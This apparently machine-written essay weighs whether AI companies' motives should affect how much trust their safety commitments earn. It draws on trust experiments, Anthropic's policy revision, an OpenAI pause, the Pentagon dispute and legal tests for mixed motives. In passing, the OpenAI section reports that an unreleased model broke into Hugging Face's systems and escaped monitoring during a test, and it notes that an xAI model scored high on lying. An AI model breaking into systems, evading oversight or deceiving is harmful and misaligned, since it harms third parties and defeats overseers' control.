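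People don't treat all lies alike, either. Levine and Schweitzer (2014) found in *Prosocial Lies* that lies meant to help the listener made people more willing to pass money to the liar. The same kind of lie made people less trusting in a different game, where players could rely on a partner's statement or check it. These results match the mixed verdict on the version of Tarn that lied to keep thieves away from a model.

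### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared failures of competence with failures of integrity. Participants played a hiring manager and watched a recorded interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Apologising won back more trust than denying the accusation when she was accused of not knowing the rules well enough, but denial worked better when she was accused of doing it on purpose.

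Kim and colleagues explain this by what people assume about ability and honesty. A good player can have a bad day, but people doubt that a bad player could hit a home run, so one home run is strong evidence of talent. For honesty, bad conduct is the stronger evidence. Dishonest people often behave honestly, because someone is watching or because honesty happens to benefit them, but people expect an honest person never to embezzle, so one theft outweighs years of ordinary good conduct.

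This could be sound reasoning as well as strong feeling. Suppose honest executives would give a false reason for a policy change 2% of the time, and dishonest ones 30% of the time. One proven lie then raises the odds that the executives are dishonest by a factor of 15 (30% divided by 2%). One truthful explanation raises the odds that they are honest by a factor of only 1.4 (98% divided by 70%). But the studies measured what people assume about honest and dishonest individuals, not how often either kind lies.

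Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy had design flaws that the company discovered through experience, which would be a failure of competence, while Tegmark charges that its executives are two-faced, which would be a failure of integrity. If people reason as Kim and colleagues suggest, they will care more about which account is true than about how much of the policy Anthropic removed.

The results also give a company accused of bad faith a reason to deny the charge whether or not it is true, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two further laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which silence was a poor way to repair trust after either kind of failure. Since silence does little to repair trust, a company's choice to stay silent may be evidence about its motive, although its lawyers may have insisted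 on it.

### Blame for a harm someone chose

Some reactions to motive have nothing to do with prediction. In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) paired 112 students in Zurich for a game that each pair played once. Both players started with 12 points, each worth a Swiss franc. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second player or send them up to 6, which the experimenters tripled. The second player could then reward the first by sending points, or punish the first by spending points, with each point spent removing three from the first player.

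In some pairs the first player chose what to do. In the others, a roll of dice determined the first player's move, with odds that matched how people had behaved in an earlier experiment.

| What happened to the second player | Average response if the first player chose | Average response if dice decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lost 6 points | First player lost 8.09 points | First player lost 1.43 points |
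| Gained 18 points | First player received 6.55 points | First player received 1.39 points |

People punished the same loss more than five times as heavily when another person had chosen it as when dice had decided it. They would never play with that person again, so punishing couldn't protect them from another loss. Almost a third of those facing the dice never punished or rewarded at all, while everyone who faced a human choice did so at least once.

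The punishment result fits earlier experiments better than the reward result does. Falk and colleagues list several studies that found little or no evidence that people reward good intentions, though Falk and colleagues think weaknesses in the studies' designs may explain this. If people respond more to bad intentions than to good ones, a company will lose more sympathy by breaking a promise for selfish reasons than it gains by keeping one for good reasons.

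A revision of a safety framework is never an accident, so the comparison with dice is of little use for comparing good and bad motives for the same deliberate act. Falk and colleagues describe a related experiment that is more useful. One player proposed how to split ten points, and the other could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. People rejected an offer of two points 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered five, but only 9% of the time when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all ten.

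Falk and colleagues suggest that this is why politicians and business leaders so often say there is no alternative. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone. An assessor can check such a claim without knowing anyone's motives, by asking what else the company could have done. Anthropic could have chosen a narrower revision.

### When a company admits its own interest

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier asked how people react when a company says openly that supporting a good cause will also make it money. They gave 160 students scenarios about unnamed companies, as Coppock (2003) describes in *Coming Clean*. In one, a software firm paid its staff to tutor people who couldn't use computers. Some versions mentioned only the social benefit, while others added that the firm hoped to expand the market for its products.

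When the firm's interest was obvious, students thought worse of the firm if it kept quiet about that interest, and admitting it did no apparent harm. But when students hadn't noticed the interest themselves, the admission lowered their opinion of the firm. Students objected more to what looked like an attempt to deceive them than to the profit.

People know that AI companies want to sell their models, so a company that loosens a rule risks little by saying that competition was one reason. This makes an admission such as Kaplan's remark about rivals less impressive. A company's choice to claim that commercial pressure played no part is more informative, because its audience has good reason to doubt the claim.

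Research on hypocrisy supports the same conclusion. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that condemning bad behaviour makes a person look moral, more so than claiming to behave well. People judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied directly about their own conduct, but did not think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned something and admitted doing it themselves. One of the studies gave four scenarios to each of 619 people online, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

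On this account, critics have less reason to resent Anthropic for building AI while warning about it, which the company discusses openly, than for any period when it let people believe in a commitment it no longer meant to keep. However, the participants knew exactly what each character had done and said, whereas people disagree about what Anthropic did and said.

### Do people who consider motive predict better?

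All these studies measured reactions. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such reactions are accurate. Participants decided whether to pay to help somebody, and in one experiment they could choose whether to find out the exact cost first. Other people trusted those who helped without checking the cost more than those who checked and then helped. This trust was justified, because the people who hadn't checked later behaved more honourably when trusted with money.

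This is the best evidence that considering motive can improve a prediction, because both groups had helped and differed only in how they decided to help. It also supports the assumption in the sealed-envelope game that people who look at the temptation once will do so again. But the sums were small, the second decision followed soon after the first, and participants were more likely to help without checking if they knew others could see. A company can likewise fake uncalculating commitment if it knows people admire it.

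One act is a weaker guide to conduct over longer periods and in different situations. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child's behavior on one test only weakly predicted behavior on another, with an average correlation of about 0.2. Combining several tests gave much better predictions. An assessor should therefore be cautious about inferring a company's whole character from one revision, and should expect to learn most about similar decisions.

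Adults with money at stake can be more predictable. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined the records of American financial advisers and found that those with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This comparison is based on what advisers did, and it isn't clear from the records whether knowing their reasons would have improved the prediction.

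These findings support discounting for bad faith, though probably by less than people are inclined to. None of them concerns an organisation whose staff, owners and competitors change from year to year. The experimenters also fixed the motives or could observe them, whereas someone judging an AI company has to guess. The small stakes are harder to interpret. Students who lose a few dollars may not react as regulators would, but motive could matter more when billions of dollars are at stake, because selfish and conscientious people then have the most reason to behave differently.

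### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* treated the competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework as a sign of growing competitive pressure, which was a common reading. Anyone who concluded that OpenAI was an opportunist would have expected it to press on when safety required sacrifices.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down instead. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Then on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model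 by rewarding it for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

The company also began to monitor its most capable models much more closely during training, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It spoke of "great cost and delays" to its research. In the same post, it said it would change its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this change as a rewrite.

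People who had read the framework closely had less reason to be surprised. Besides the competitor clause, the 2025 text required OpenAI to put safeguards in place while developing any model at the Critical level, even one it did not plan to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra because the framework required it. A content-only assessor would have predicted this better than a critic who had dismissed the whole document because of one clause. OpenAI described the two-week pause, however, as a response to the Hugging Face breach, and the pause may have gone beyond what the framework required.

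On a favourable reading, OpenAI kept its promise when doing so required a sacrifice, which is the kind of case Yudkowsky could hardly remember. But the pause was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that the large run had restarted on 28 August, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that the company planned to release it soon with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed the release by some weeks. The extra monitoring may be the greater sacrifice, because OpenAI has to pay for it for as long as it continues.

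OpenAI also had good selfish reasons to slow down. A model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes OpenAI to lawsuits and could break into OpenAI's own systems too. Much of the work during the pause went into fixing weaknesses in its research network.

Legal risk could also explain the decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so ignoring the rule on Critical models would have been risky. American lawmakers were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents too, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

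Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. That was a failure of competence, and OpenAI's admission of it should count somewhat in its favor. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before these events, which would be more serious if true. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Until someone settles the facts, an assessor shouldn't give the newspaper's report much weight in either direction.

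The rewritten framework could eventually be better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. If the new framework includes that requirement and keeps the duty to protect Critical models during development, it will be hard to attribute the August pause to bad publicity alone. If OpenAI drops the duty soon after learning how burdensome it is, the pause will look more like a burden the company accepted once and did not want to accept again.

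### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it kept two other limits despite the American government's threats to punish it. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon rejected these restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

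A federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said.

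Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of character than a pause under public pressure, because the strongest pressure was against refusing and Anthropic knew about the threat before it gave its final answer. Anthropic was not avoiding legal risk either, since refusing led to months of litigation. Someone who had decided from the dropped pause that Anthropic would abandon any principle for money would have wrongly expected it to give in.

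A self-interested explanation is still possible. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company with revenue already running at billions of dollars a year. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they cared about safety, and some might have left if the company had given in. The refusal also won it considerable public sympathy, and Claude briefly became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. However, the designation put far more business at risk than the contract was worth, and nobody could have been sure in advance that customers would approve.

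The larger difficulty is that refusing a customer is very different from pausing development of a new model. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon and still compete with OpenAI and Google for other customers, but a long pause would put its whole business at risk. Anthropic also still believed in the two limits it defended, but by February it no longer believed in the pause.

Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic will do whatever it thinks is right at the time therefore fits both decisions. It is more flattering than Tegmark's view, and the Pentagon dispute supports it. But the dispute provides almost no evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a promise it no longer agreed with, which is what people relying on its remaining commitment to delay most need to know.

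### How much one case can change the estimate

The calculation depends on how much more likely a steady company was than an opportunist to act as these companies did. Outside pressure narrows that difference because it gives an opportunist reasons to behave well. In the next table, each company starts with a 0.30 chance of being steady, the estimate reached after a weakening revision. At that chance, the credibility of a very costly promise is 0.38. The rates are again invented.

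| How an assessor reads the case | Steady company would do this | Opportunist would do this | New probability that the company is steady | New credibility of a costly promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused mainly because of outside pressure | 90% | 75% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI could have carried on without much trouble | 90% | 45% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic expected the refusal to help it with staff and customers | 60% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
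| Anthropic expected the refusal to do it serious harm | 60% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.58 |

These decisions barely change the estimate on the least generous readings, but on the most generous reading of the Pentagon dispute, one decision undoes all the damage from the revision. That probably overstates the decision's effect, because the calculation assumes a company is the same kind of actor in every situation. If companies are anything like Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, the refusal should raise trust in Anthropic's other limits on how customers use Claude more than it raises trust in a promise to stop training.

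An assessor also has to choose cases carefully. Defenders of Anthropic bring up the Pentagon and its critics bring up the pause, so both can support an existing opinion with a real decision. It would be fairer to list every time that keeping a safety commitment required a sacrifice and record what the company did, including when it quietly kept its word. Nobody has published such a list. Until someone does, it helps to write down what each possible outcome would show before the company decides. An assessor could do this for OpenAI's new framework before reading it.

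## Attributing reasons to a company whose members disagree

In the calculations so far, a company was a single actor, either steady or opportunistic. In practice, dozens of people may shape a company's safety framework, and they can support the same change for different reasons. An assessor who wants to use the company's motive as evidence has to work out what it means for a company to have a motive.

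### Four places to look for a motive

The simplest approach is to treat the official statement as the motive. It is public, and outsiders can ask the company to defend it. But communications staff may have written it after the decision, and the directors may have voted for other reasons.

An assessor could look instead at the people whose votes decided the matter. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a motive, but it can be hard to tell who decided. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, so an adviser who drafts a proposal may influence it more than a director who votes for it. Outsiders can also get people's roles wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes a remark about no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member. Karnofsky, who describes himself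 as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, has used a very similar phrase. If the remark was his, readers of the article would wrongly think that the speaker had a vote.

In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the philosopher Peter French looked for a company's motive in its procedures. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart showing who may decide what and rules, including its established policies, for recognising when a decision is the company's own. If people in the right positions follow the rules, and their decision carries out an established policy, then the company has acted for its own reasons. In French's example, an executive votes for Gulf Oil to join a uranium cartel because he was bribed. The bribe is the executive's reason, but Gulf's reason depends on which of its policies the cartel served.

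On French's theory, staying competitive could be one of Anthropic's own reasons for the revision even if no director voted for it in order to make money. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says the company's "race to the top" strategy works only if the company practising it is at the frontier. A rule that might have taken Anthropic away from the frontier for years therefore conflicted with an established strategy, whatever the directors felt about it. Karnofsky also says that one of the company's Risk Reports sets out a policy of balancing risk reduction against business needs.

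The philosopher John Danley objected that companies often don't make decisions the way their charts and rules describe. Even when they do, the procedure may show who had the authority to decide but not why they decided as they did. In May 2025, critics accused Anthropic of backing away from an earlier safety commitment, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's "defined process" for changing its policy, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. That reply addressed who had the authority to change the policy, but the critics also wanted to know why the company changed it.

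Finally, an assessor could look at the company's incentives. If any executives facing the same investors and rivals would have dropped the commitment, the private thoughts of those in charge explain very little about why the company dropped it.

### A unanimous vote without an agreed reason

A hypothetical board of three directors, an engineer, a former diplomat and a banker, is voting on whether to drop a commitment to pause. The engineer supports the change because, in the engineer's view, nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the danger thresholds. The diplomat thinks the measurements are good enough but a pause would be pointless because rivals will not stop. The banker finds both arguments weak and wants the change because delay costs revenue. All three agree that the revision is justified if, and only if, at least one of these reasons is good enough.

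| Director | Is the measurement problem a good enough reason? | Is the behaviour of rivals? | Is the lost revenue? | Approve the revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Diplomat | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Banker | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Board | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | Yes, 3–0 |

All three directors vote for the revision, each for a different reason that the other two reject. No single vote is decisive, because the revision would have passed with any two. Although each director's views are consistent, the board's are not, because a majority rejects each reason and all three directors accept that a board that rejects all three reasons should keep the commitment.

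The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. The outcome can depend on what the chair asks the directors to vote on. The revision passes if they vote on it directly, but fails if they vote on each reason and then do whatever follows from the results.

Replacing majority voting with another method doesn't remove the difficulty. In "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002), List and Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members might hold, gives every member equal weight, and treats every question the same way.

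American judges often interpret an unclear law by asking what Congress intended. In "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle calls legislative intent an oxymoron, because hundreds of members may each have an intention without these adding up to one that belongs to Congress. His argument relies partly on the fact that majority preferences can be circular. For example, a majority of the three directors could prefer setting new thresholds to adding an escape clause about careless rivals, a different majority could prefer the escape clause to dropping the pause altogether, and another could prefer dropping the pause to setting new thresholds.

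| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | New thresholds | Escape clause | Drop the pause |
| Diplomat | Escape clause | Drop the pause | New thresholds |
| Banker | Drop the pause | New thresholds | Escape clause |

Two of the three directors prefer new thresholds to an escape clause, two prefer an escape clause to dropping the pause, and two prefer dropping the pause to new thresholds. Whichever option the board adopts, a majority would have preferred another. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair's reasons for choosing that order may then explain the result better than the directors' reasons for their votes. At a company like Anthropic, where two officers decide what to put before the board, this is a good reason to pay particular attention to those officers'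 motives.

### How a divided board can answer for its reasons

List and Pettit are more optimistic than Shepsle. In *Group Agency* (2011), they accept that a group can't always form its judgements by counting those of its members, but they argue that it can still be an agent if it can notice and correct conflicts among its judgements. The three directors could hold a trial vote, see that they have approved a change while rejecting every reason for it, and discuss what to do. They might keep the commitment after all, or agree that the company will rely on the engineer's reason.

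If the board adopts the engineer's reason, it becomes the company's reason, and the company has to answer for it even though two directors personally reject it. If someone later invents a reliable way to measure the thresholds, outsiders could ask the company to restore the commitment, and the company could not defend a refusal by saying that most of the board had never cared about measurement.

An adopted reason is not yet a motive, because it may not have influenced anyone's vote. It can become one if it guides what the company does next, such as funding research on measurement and reviewing its thresholds when the methods improve. If the company does neither, an assessor should suspect that the board chose the reason because it sounded good.

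The directors could also skip this discussion and just announce that the thresholds can't be measured. The engineer could sign the announcement honestly, but the other two directors would be giving the public a reason they think is bad, which meets the definition of bad faith. An honest announcement would say that the directors agreed on the change but disagreed about why, and it would include the banker's reason.

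The answers an assessor gets about this board depend on where they look.

| Where the assessor looks | The board's motive | Evidence an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement | Whichever reason the company published | The announcement |
| Directors' votes | Three motives, none shared by a majority | Minutes, interviews or leaks |
| Procedures and policies | Whichever reason fits the company's established policies | Its charter, strategy and past decisions |
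| Incentives | Lost revenue and lost ground to rivals, if these would have moved any board | The behaviour of other companies in the same position |

List and Pettit also argue that blaming only individuals can leave nobody accountable for serious failures. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving a Belgian port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter case against it collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty. If a company can be blamed only when a single person in it has done enough wrong, it has little reason to fix the way its people work together.

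French and another philosopher, Patricia Werhane, went further and claimed that a company's moral responsibility sometimes can't be passed down to individuals, even in principle. Garrett (1989) calls this unredistributable corporate moral responsibility and argues against it. An assessor doesn't need to settle that dispute to hold the company answerable for its announcement and also blame the banker for voting to protect revenue.

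### The reasons people gave for version 3.0

Anthropic has given several explanations for its rewrite. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes a slightly different version, in which the company named the pace of AI progress and the absence of federal rules. In its own announcement, Anthropic said that three problems together had made the old policy unworkable. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a single collective action problem, meaning that what is best for everyone depends on companies acting together. Kaplan, Karnofsky and Thomas each gave their own account.

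| Who gave the account | What they emphasised |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, who led the revision | Learning from flaws in the old policy's design |
| Kaplan, in an interview with TIME | Stopping would help nobody, and unilateral commitments made no sense while rivals raced ahead |
| Anthropic, to Business Insider | Competition and missing regulation |
| Anthropic, in its announcement | Ambiguous thresholds, politics hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone |
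| Anthropic, in the text of version 3.0 | A collective action problem |
| Thomas, an employee | No single moment at which anyone decided |

Most of these accounts are compatible. Karnofsky's main concern about the old policy's design was that it constrained Anthropic regardless of what its rivals did. He expected that pausing alone would make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. Competition is therefore part of why he thought the design was bad, and "collective action problem" is a more abstract name for much the same difficulty.

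Karnofsky's account and Anthropic's public statements differ more clearly on whether the old commitment was a mistake from the beginning. Karnofsky thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. Anthropic's statements put more weight on circumstances, such as rising competition and a political climate that had turned towards economic growth. Karnofsky says the poor outlook for regulation was already well known by then and did not prompt the revision.

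This difference affects whether outsiders can expect the commitment to return. If circumstances justified dropping it, Anthropic should consider restoring it once rivals slow down or governments regulate them. Better circumstances would not lead the company to restore it if it was badly designed. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be wise one day, but he doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance.

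Anthropic's announcement makes a demanding claim if read literally. Each of the three imaginary directors thought his or her own reason was sufficient, but Anthropic said that a *combination* of three problems created the difficulty. If governments began to require the same safeguards of every developer, two of the three problems would largely disappear, and Anthropic would owe the public a new explanation for leaving the old rule out. Someone who had read only the statement to Business Insider would have no reason to think that better measurement mattered, because the company didn't mention it there.

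People at Anthropic also described the size of the change differently. Mowshowitz quotes Kaplan telling TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Karnofsky called the move away from implied unilateral commitments the biggest change in version 3.0, and Anthropic's changelog describes the new version as "a comprehensive rewrite". Kaplan may have meant that the company's aims hadn't changed, but his remark would mislead anyone who relied on it to learn what had happened to the commitments.

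Thomas's account seems at first to contradict the board's vote. Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked when Anthropic decided that its commitments depended on favourable conditions. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas said Ó hÉigeartaigh was assuming more formality than companies usually have. He said that no secret policy defined exactly how binding a commitment was, and that staff had relied on what they knew of the authors' intentions, on something like case law, and on drafts of clearer policies that took a very long time to finish.

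The board approved version 3.0 on a particular day, but staff may have been changing how they understood the old commitments for a year or more by then. This makes it harder to identify a single motive, even for one person. Someone who began to favour the change in early 2025 and someone who approved it in early 2026 faced different models, rivals and politics.

In the week of the revision, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei a Friday deadline in the Pentagon dispute, which could suggest that the dispute prompted the change. Firstpost reports that an unnamed source denied any connection. Thomas's account supports the denial, because he says drafts much like the final version had been widely visible to staff for at least three months. The deadline is therefore unlikely to have shaped the text, though it could have influenced the day of publication.

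Nobody at Anthropic gave the banker's reason. Kaplan came closest when he said that a company that stopped while others went ahead would probably "lose relevance as an innovator". Habryka, a critic, says in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that the employees who had assured him about the old policy were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Their wealth gives them a possible motive, and people moved by money would have good reason to give a different explanation. But an employee who sincerely thinks a pause would be useless also gets richer if the company carries on, so we can't tell from the money whether an employee is sincere.

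Karnofsky explains the variety more charitably. He says people tell different stories about what changed because they understood the original policy's purpose differently, and he believes both his account and the leadership's are honest. That may well be right. If so, version 3.0 would resemble the three directors' vote, except that no public record sets out each director's reasons.

The best available evidence concerns the people who proposed the change. Anthropic named Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he and Amodei probably made the formal proposal. Kaplan stressed competition. According to Semafor, Amodei had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In October he defended the revision as necessary for flexibility, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. If an assessor has to name one motive for the company, competition is the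 best supported. Karnofsky's explanation is more detailed, but it is evidence of why an influential adviser wanted the change, and the people above him may have agreed to it for reasons closer to Kaplan's.

### Would anyone in charge have done the same?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, thinks personal motives are largely irrelevant. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that when companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, competition will gradually weaken the rules even if nobody is negligent. A company that pauses falls behind those that don't, and it loses more as the stakes rise.

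Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, nineteen months before version 3.0, when they argued that companies would discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing firms that provide the money will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore behave much like one that cares only about profit, even if its founders care about safety.

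Their prediction came true, which counts in favour of the theory. The Future of Life Institute also found in its index that four leading companies, with very different leaders, all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and this supports the theory too.

People who use the theory to defend Anthropic can blame incentives rather than bad faith, but they should then place very little trust in the company's promises that require the largest sacrifices. In the earlier calculation, steady companies had a 20% chance of weakening a commitment and opportunists had a 70% chance. Suppose strong competition raises the figure for steady companies to 65%. A weakening revision is then almost no evidence about character, and lowers the probability that the company is steady only from 0.60 to 0.58. But the same pressure would also make steady companies less likely to keep promises that require large sacrifices.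 If they would halt training as promised only 30% of the time, against 20% for opportunists, the credibility of that promise is about 0.26 both before and after the revision. In the original calculation, credibility fell about as low (0.25) only after evidence of a commercial motive.

One objection to this view is that it excuses everybody. Executives who dropped the pause may still deserve blame even if any other executive would have done the same, just as a getaway driver does even if the gang could easily have found another driver. The pressure that Hermle and Leicht describe also applies only to companies that insist on staying at the frontier, and their leaders chose that aim. Amodei himself argues in his November essay that the decisions of AI developers and governments can make the danger larger or smaller. Someone who believes that can cite incentives to explain why a choice was hard,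 but can hardly use them to deny that there was a choice.

The theory also has trouble explaining why companies under similar pressure behave differently. Gallagher gives several examples from 2025 and 2026:

- xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding.
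- OpenAI classified a coding model as highly capable at hacking, but did not apply all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. It said that the wording was ambiguous.
- Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode and at first pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. It later said that it had carried out additional ones.
- Anthropic rewrote its rule and announced the change.

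How a company gives way matters to an assessor, even though a defender of the theory could say that all four companies gave way and only their methods differed. A company that ignores a published limit a week after setting it has behaved worse than one that publicly withdraws a limit before reaching it, and incentives that both companies share can't explain the difference.

Some companies have also accepted delays that a simple profit-seeker might have avoided. Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems against attack. Constantin reports Amodei's estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz thinks that other legitimate considerations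 forced several of the decisions for which Amodei claims credit. Even so, a theory that leaders make no difference would not have predicted a four-month wait.

The incentive theory is more convincing as an account of the limits on a company's choices. Investors, customers and rivals determine how much a company can give up before it falls behind, and its leaders decide how much of that to give up for safety. On this version, Anthropic could hold Mythos back without falling behind because it was already ahead, and it could pause general releases in November, as Eadicicco reported, if the pause was short enough. The pause of several years that Karnofsky feared under the old policy would have been a much larger sacrifice, and few boards, whatever their character, would have agreed to it while their rivals kept going.

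If that is right, the motives of Anthropic's leaders probably had little effect on whether the company would eventually abandon a pause of that length, but they could have greatly affected what replaced it. Under the same competitive pressure, Anthropic could still have chosen a narrower revision or warned the public earlier. An assessor who wants to learn about the leaders should therefore look most closely at the choices that competition did not force on them.

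## Weighing mixed motives with the tests that courts use

Courts have long had to judge the motives of divided boards and councils. A judge may have to decide whether a school board dropped a teacher for his opinions or for his temper, when its members clearly disliked both. The judge must rule even if nobody can say what the board's motive was, so American courts have developed practical tests for when a bad motive invalidates a decision.

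### Four tests

Andrew Verstein's *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (2018) compares the tests courts use for mixed motives across many areas of American law, from employment discrimination to insider trading and income tax. More than a thousand tests are possible, but courts commonly use only four.

| Test | When a revision is tainted | Where American courts have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Any motive | An improper motive played any part | In most state courts, when a prosecutor rejects a juror partly because of race |
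| Primary motive | An improper motive was stronger than the proper ones | In tax cases, such as whether a man backed a firm's debts mainly to protect his salary |
| But-for motive | The company would not have made the revision without the improper motive | In claims of age discrimination at work |
| Sole motive | The improper motive was the only one | Before 1994, in claims that an employer had punished somebody for military service |

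All four tests require a list of improper motives. Courts take theirs from the law, which forbids employers from dismissing someone for being black, for example. No law forbids an AI company from wanting revenue, so an assessor has to decide which motives count as improper. A reasonable choice is the wish to avoid a safeguard's cost regardless of the danger, and this is what "commercial motive" means in the examples below.

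The tests don't quite fall in a line from strict to lenient. Suppose a company revises its framework whenever the reasons for doing so total at least 10 points.

| Proper reasons | Commercial motive | Any motive | Primary motive | But-for motive | Sole motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1 point | Tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted |
| 9 points | 2 points | Tainted | Not tainted | Tainted | Not tainted |
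| 12 points | 15 points | Tainted | Tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted |
| None | 15 points | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted |

A commercial motive worth only 2 points determines the outcome when the proper reasons fall just short, while one worth 15 points changes nothing when the proper reasons were enough by themselves. Verstein criticises earlier scholars for assuming that a motive which determines the outcome must be strong.

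*The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (Verstein, 2018) reports that courts increasingly prefer the but-for test. The test also has appeal for an assessor, who can use it to judge whether the bad motive changed what the company did.

### Whether to consider motive at all

Jackson, Mississippi, once had five public swimming pools, four for white residents and one for black residents. After a court ruled against segregation, the city opened its parks, golf courses and zoo to everyone, but it closed the four pools it owned and surrendered its lease on the fifth. The city said it could not run integrated pools safely or economically. Black residents said the council had acted out of hostility to integration.

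In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the city. The majority reasoned that the closure treated both races alike, since nobody could use the pools. It also thought that judges could hardly identify the sole or dominant motive of a group of legislators, and that striking down a law for its motive would be futile because the legislators could pass it again for better reasons.

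An assessor who judges only a commitment's content would recognise all of this. But the argument from difficulty is weaker than it looks. Verstein points out that the Court rejected every inquiry into motive because of problems with two tests, and never considered others such as the but-for test. The argument from futility works only if a council can easily find a better reason and act on it, which it can't do if hostility to integration was its only reason.

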